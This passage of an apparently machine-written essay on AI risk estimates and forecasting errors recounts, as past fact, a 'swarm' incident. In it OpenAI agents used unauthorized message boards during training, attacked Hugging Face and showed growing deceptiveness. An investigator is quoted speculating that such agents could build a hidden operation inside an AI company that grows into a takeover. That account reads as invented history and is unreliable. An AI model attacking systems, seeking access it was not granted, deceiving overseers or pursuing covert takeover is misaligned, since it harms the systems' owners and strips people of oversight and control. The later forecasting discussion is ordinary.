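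People also did not stop the agents early. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The attack on Hugging Face slowed partly because many agents reached the end of their runs.

Carlsmith hoped that a frightening accident that did limited damage might make people more careful. The essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes the attack as a warning shot that "might well be the jolt society needs", but also criticizes most of society for not waking up. OpenAI did let outsiders examine over a thousand unredacted records of what its agents had done. It is still unclear whether governments and companies will accept expensive restrictions. One of the three investigators thought that a similar jump in ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company that might eventually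 grow into a takeover.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Raising only the probability of alignment difficulty, from 40% to 60%, moves the 9.9% estimate to 14.8%. If we then expect people to learn from the warning, and lower the probability of high-impact failures to 50% and of disempowerment to 30%, the estimate falls to 8.6%. The evidence for the first change is stronger, because we have already seen agents seek access that nobody meant them to have, while the stronger precautions are mostly still a prediction.

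### Whether multiplying caused the errors

Silver, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and Carlsmith all gave low credences to steps that later happened or now look likely. This could be because people who multiply credences set them too low, although people who made forecasts about AI without multiplying also set theirs too low.

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but AI seems to have done so within two years of the survey.

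Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed this about six months early. Such a forecast is a direct estimate of one date or number, so the prediction was not too low because of multiplying probabilities across a chain of premises.

Todd had made similar mistakes, including a prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. At the beginning of 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who misses this may see a score rise from 2% to 4% and expect 6% next, when 8% would continue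 the trend.

These errors could easily affect a multi-step estimate. Someone who expects slow progress will give a low credence to every step that depends on AI getting better, and multiplying those credences makes the total much too low. Multiplying enlarges the error, but the forecaster would have been wrong about a single step too.

Todd's results also share a cause, like Tom's six exams, so we shouldn't treat them as dozens of separate failures. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat their forecasts in mathematics, programming and sales at once. The results are strong evidence that people underestimated the speed of AI progress during this period, but much weaker evidence that they always will.

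Some forecasters erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers, helped to write *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in the story, and they later raised this to about 75%. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but it was still too fast overall. It underestimated sales, however, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

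Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on economic output or employment, and by October 2026 it hadn't. People had underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but not how quickly it would change the economy as a whole.

Carlsmith's first two premises are about what people can build and whether they will want it, so Todd's results support raising the probability of both. High-impact failures and disempowerment depend more on how much control people give AI systems and how they respond when something goes wrong. Forecasters who expected slower progress in mathematics and sales may be wrong about those as well, but we can't infer the direction of the error from their past mistakes.
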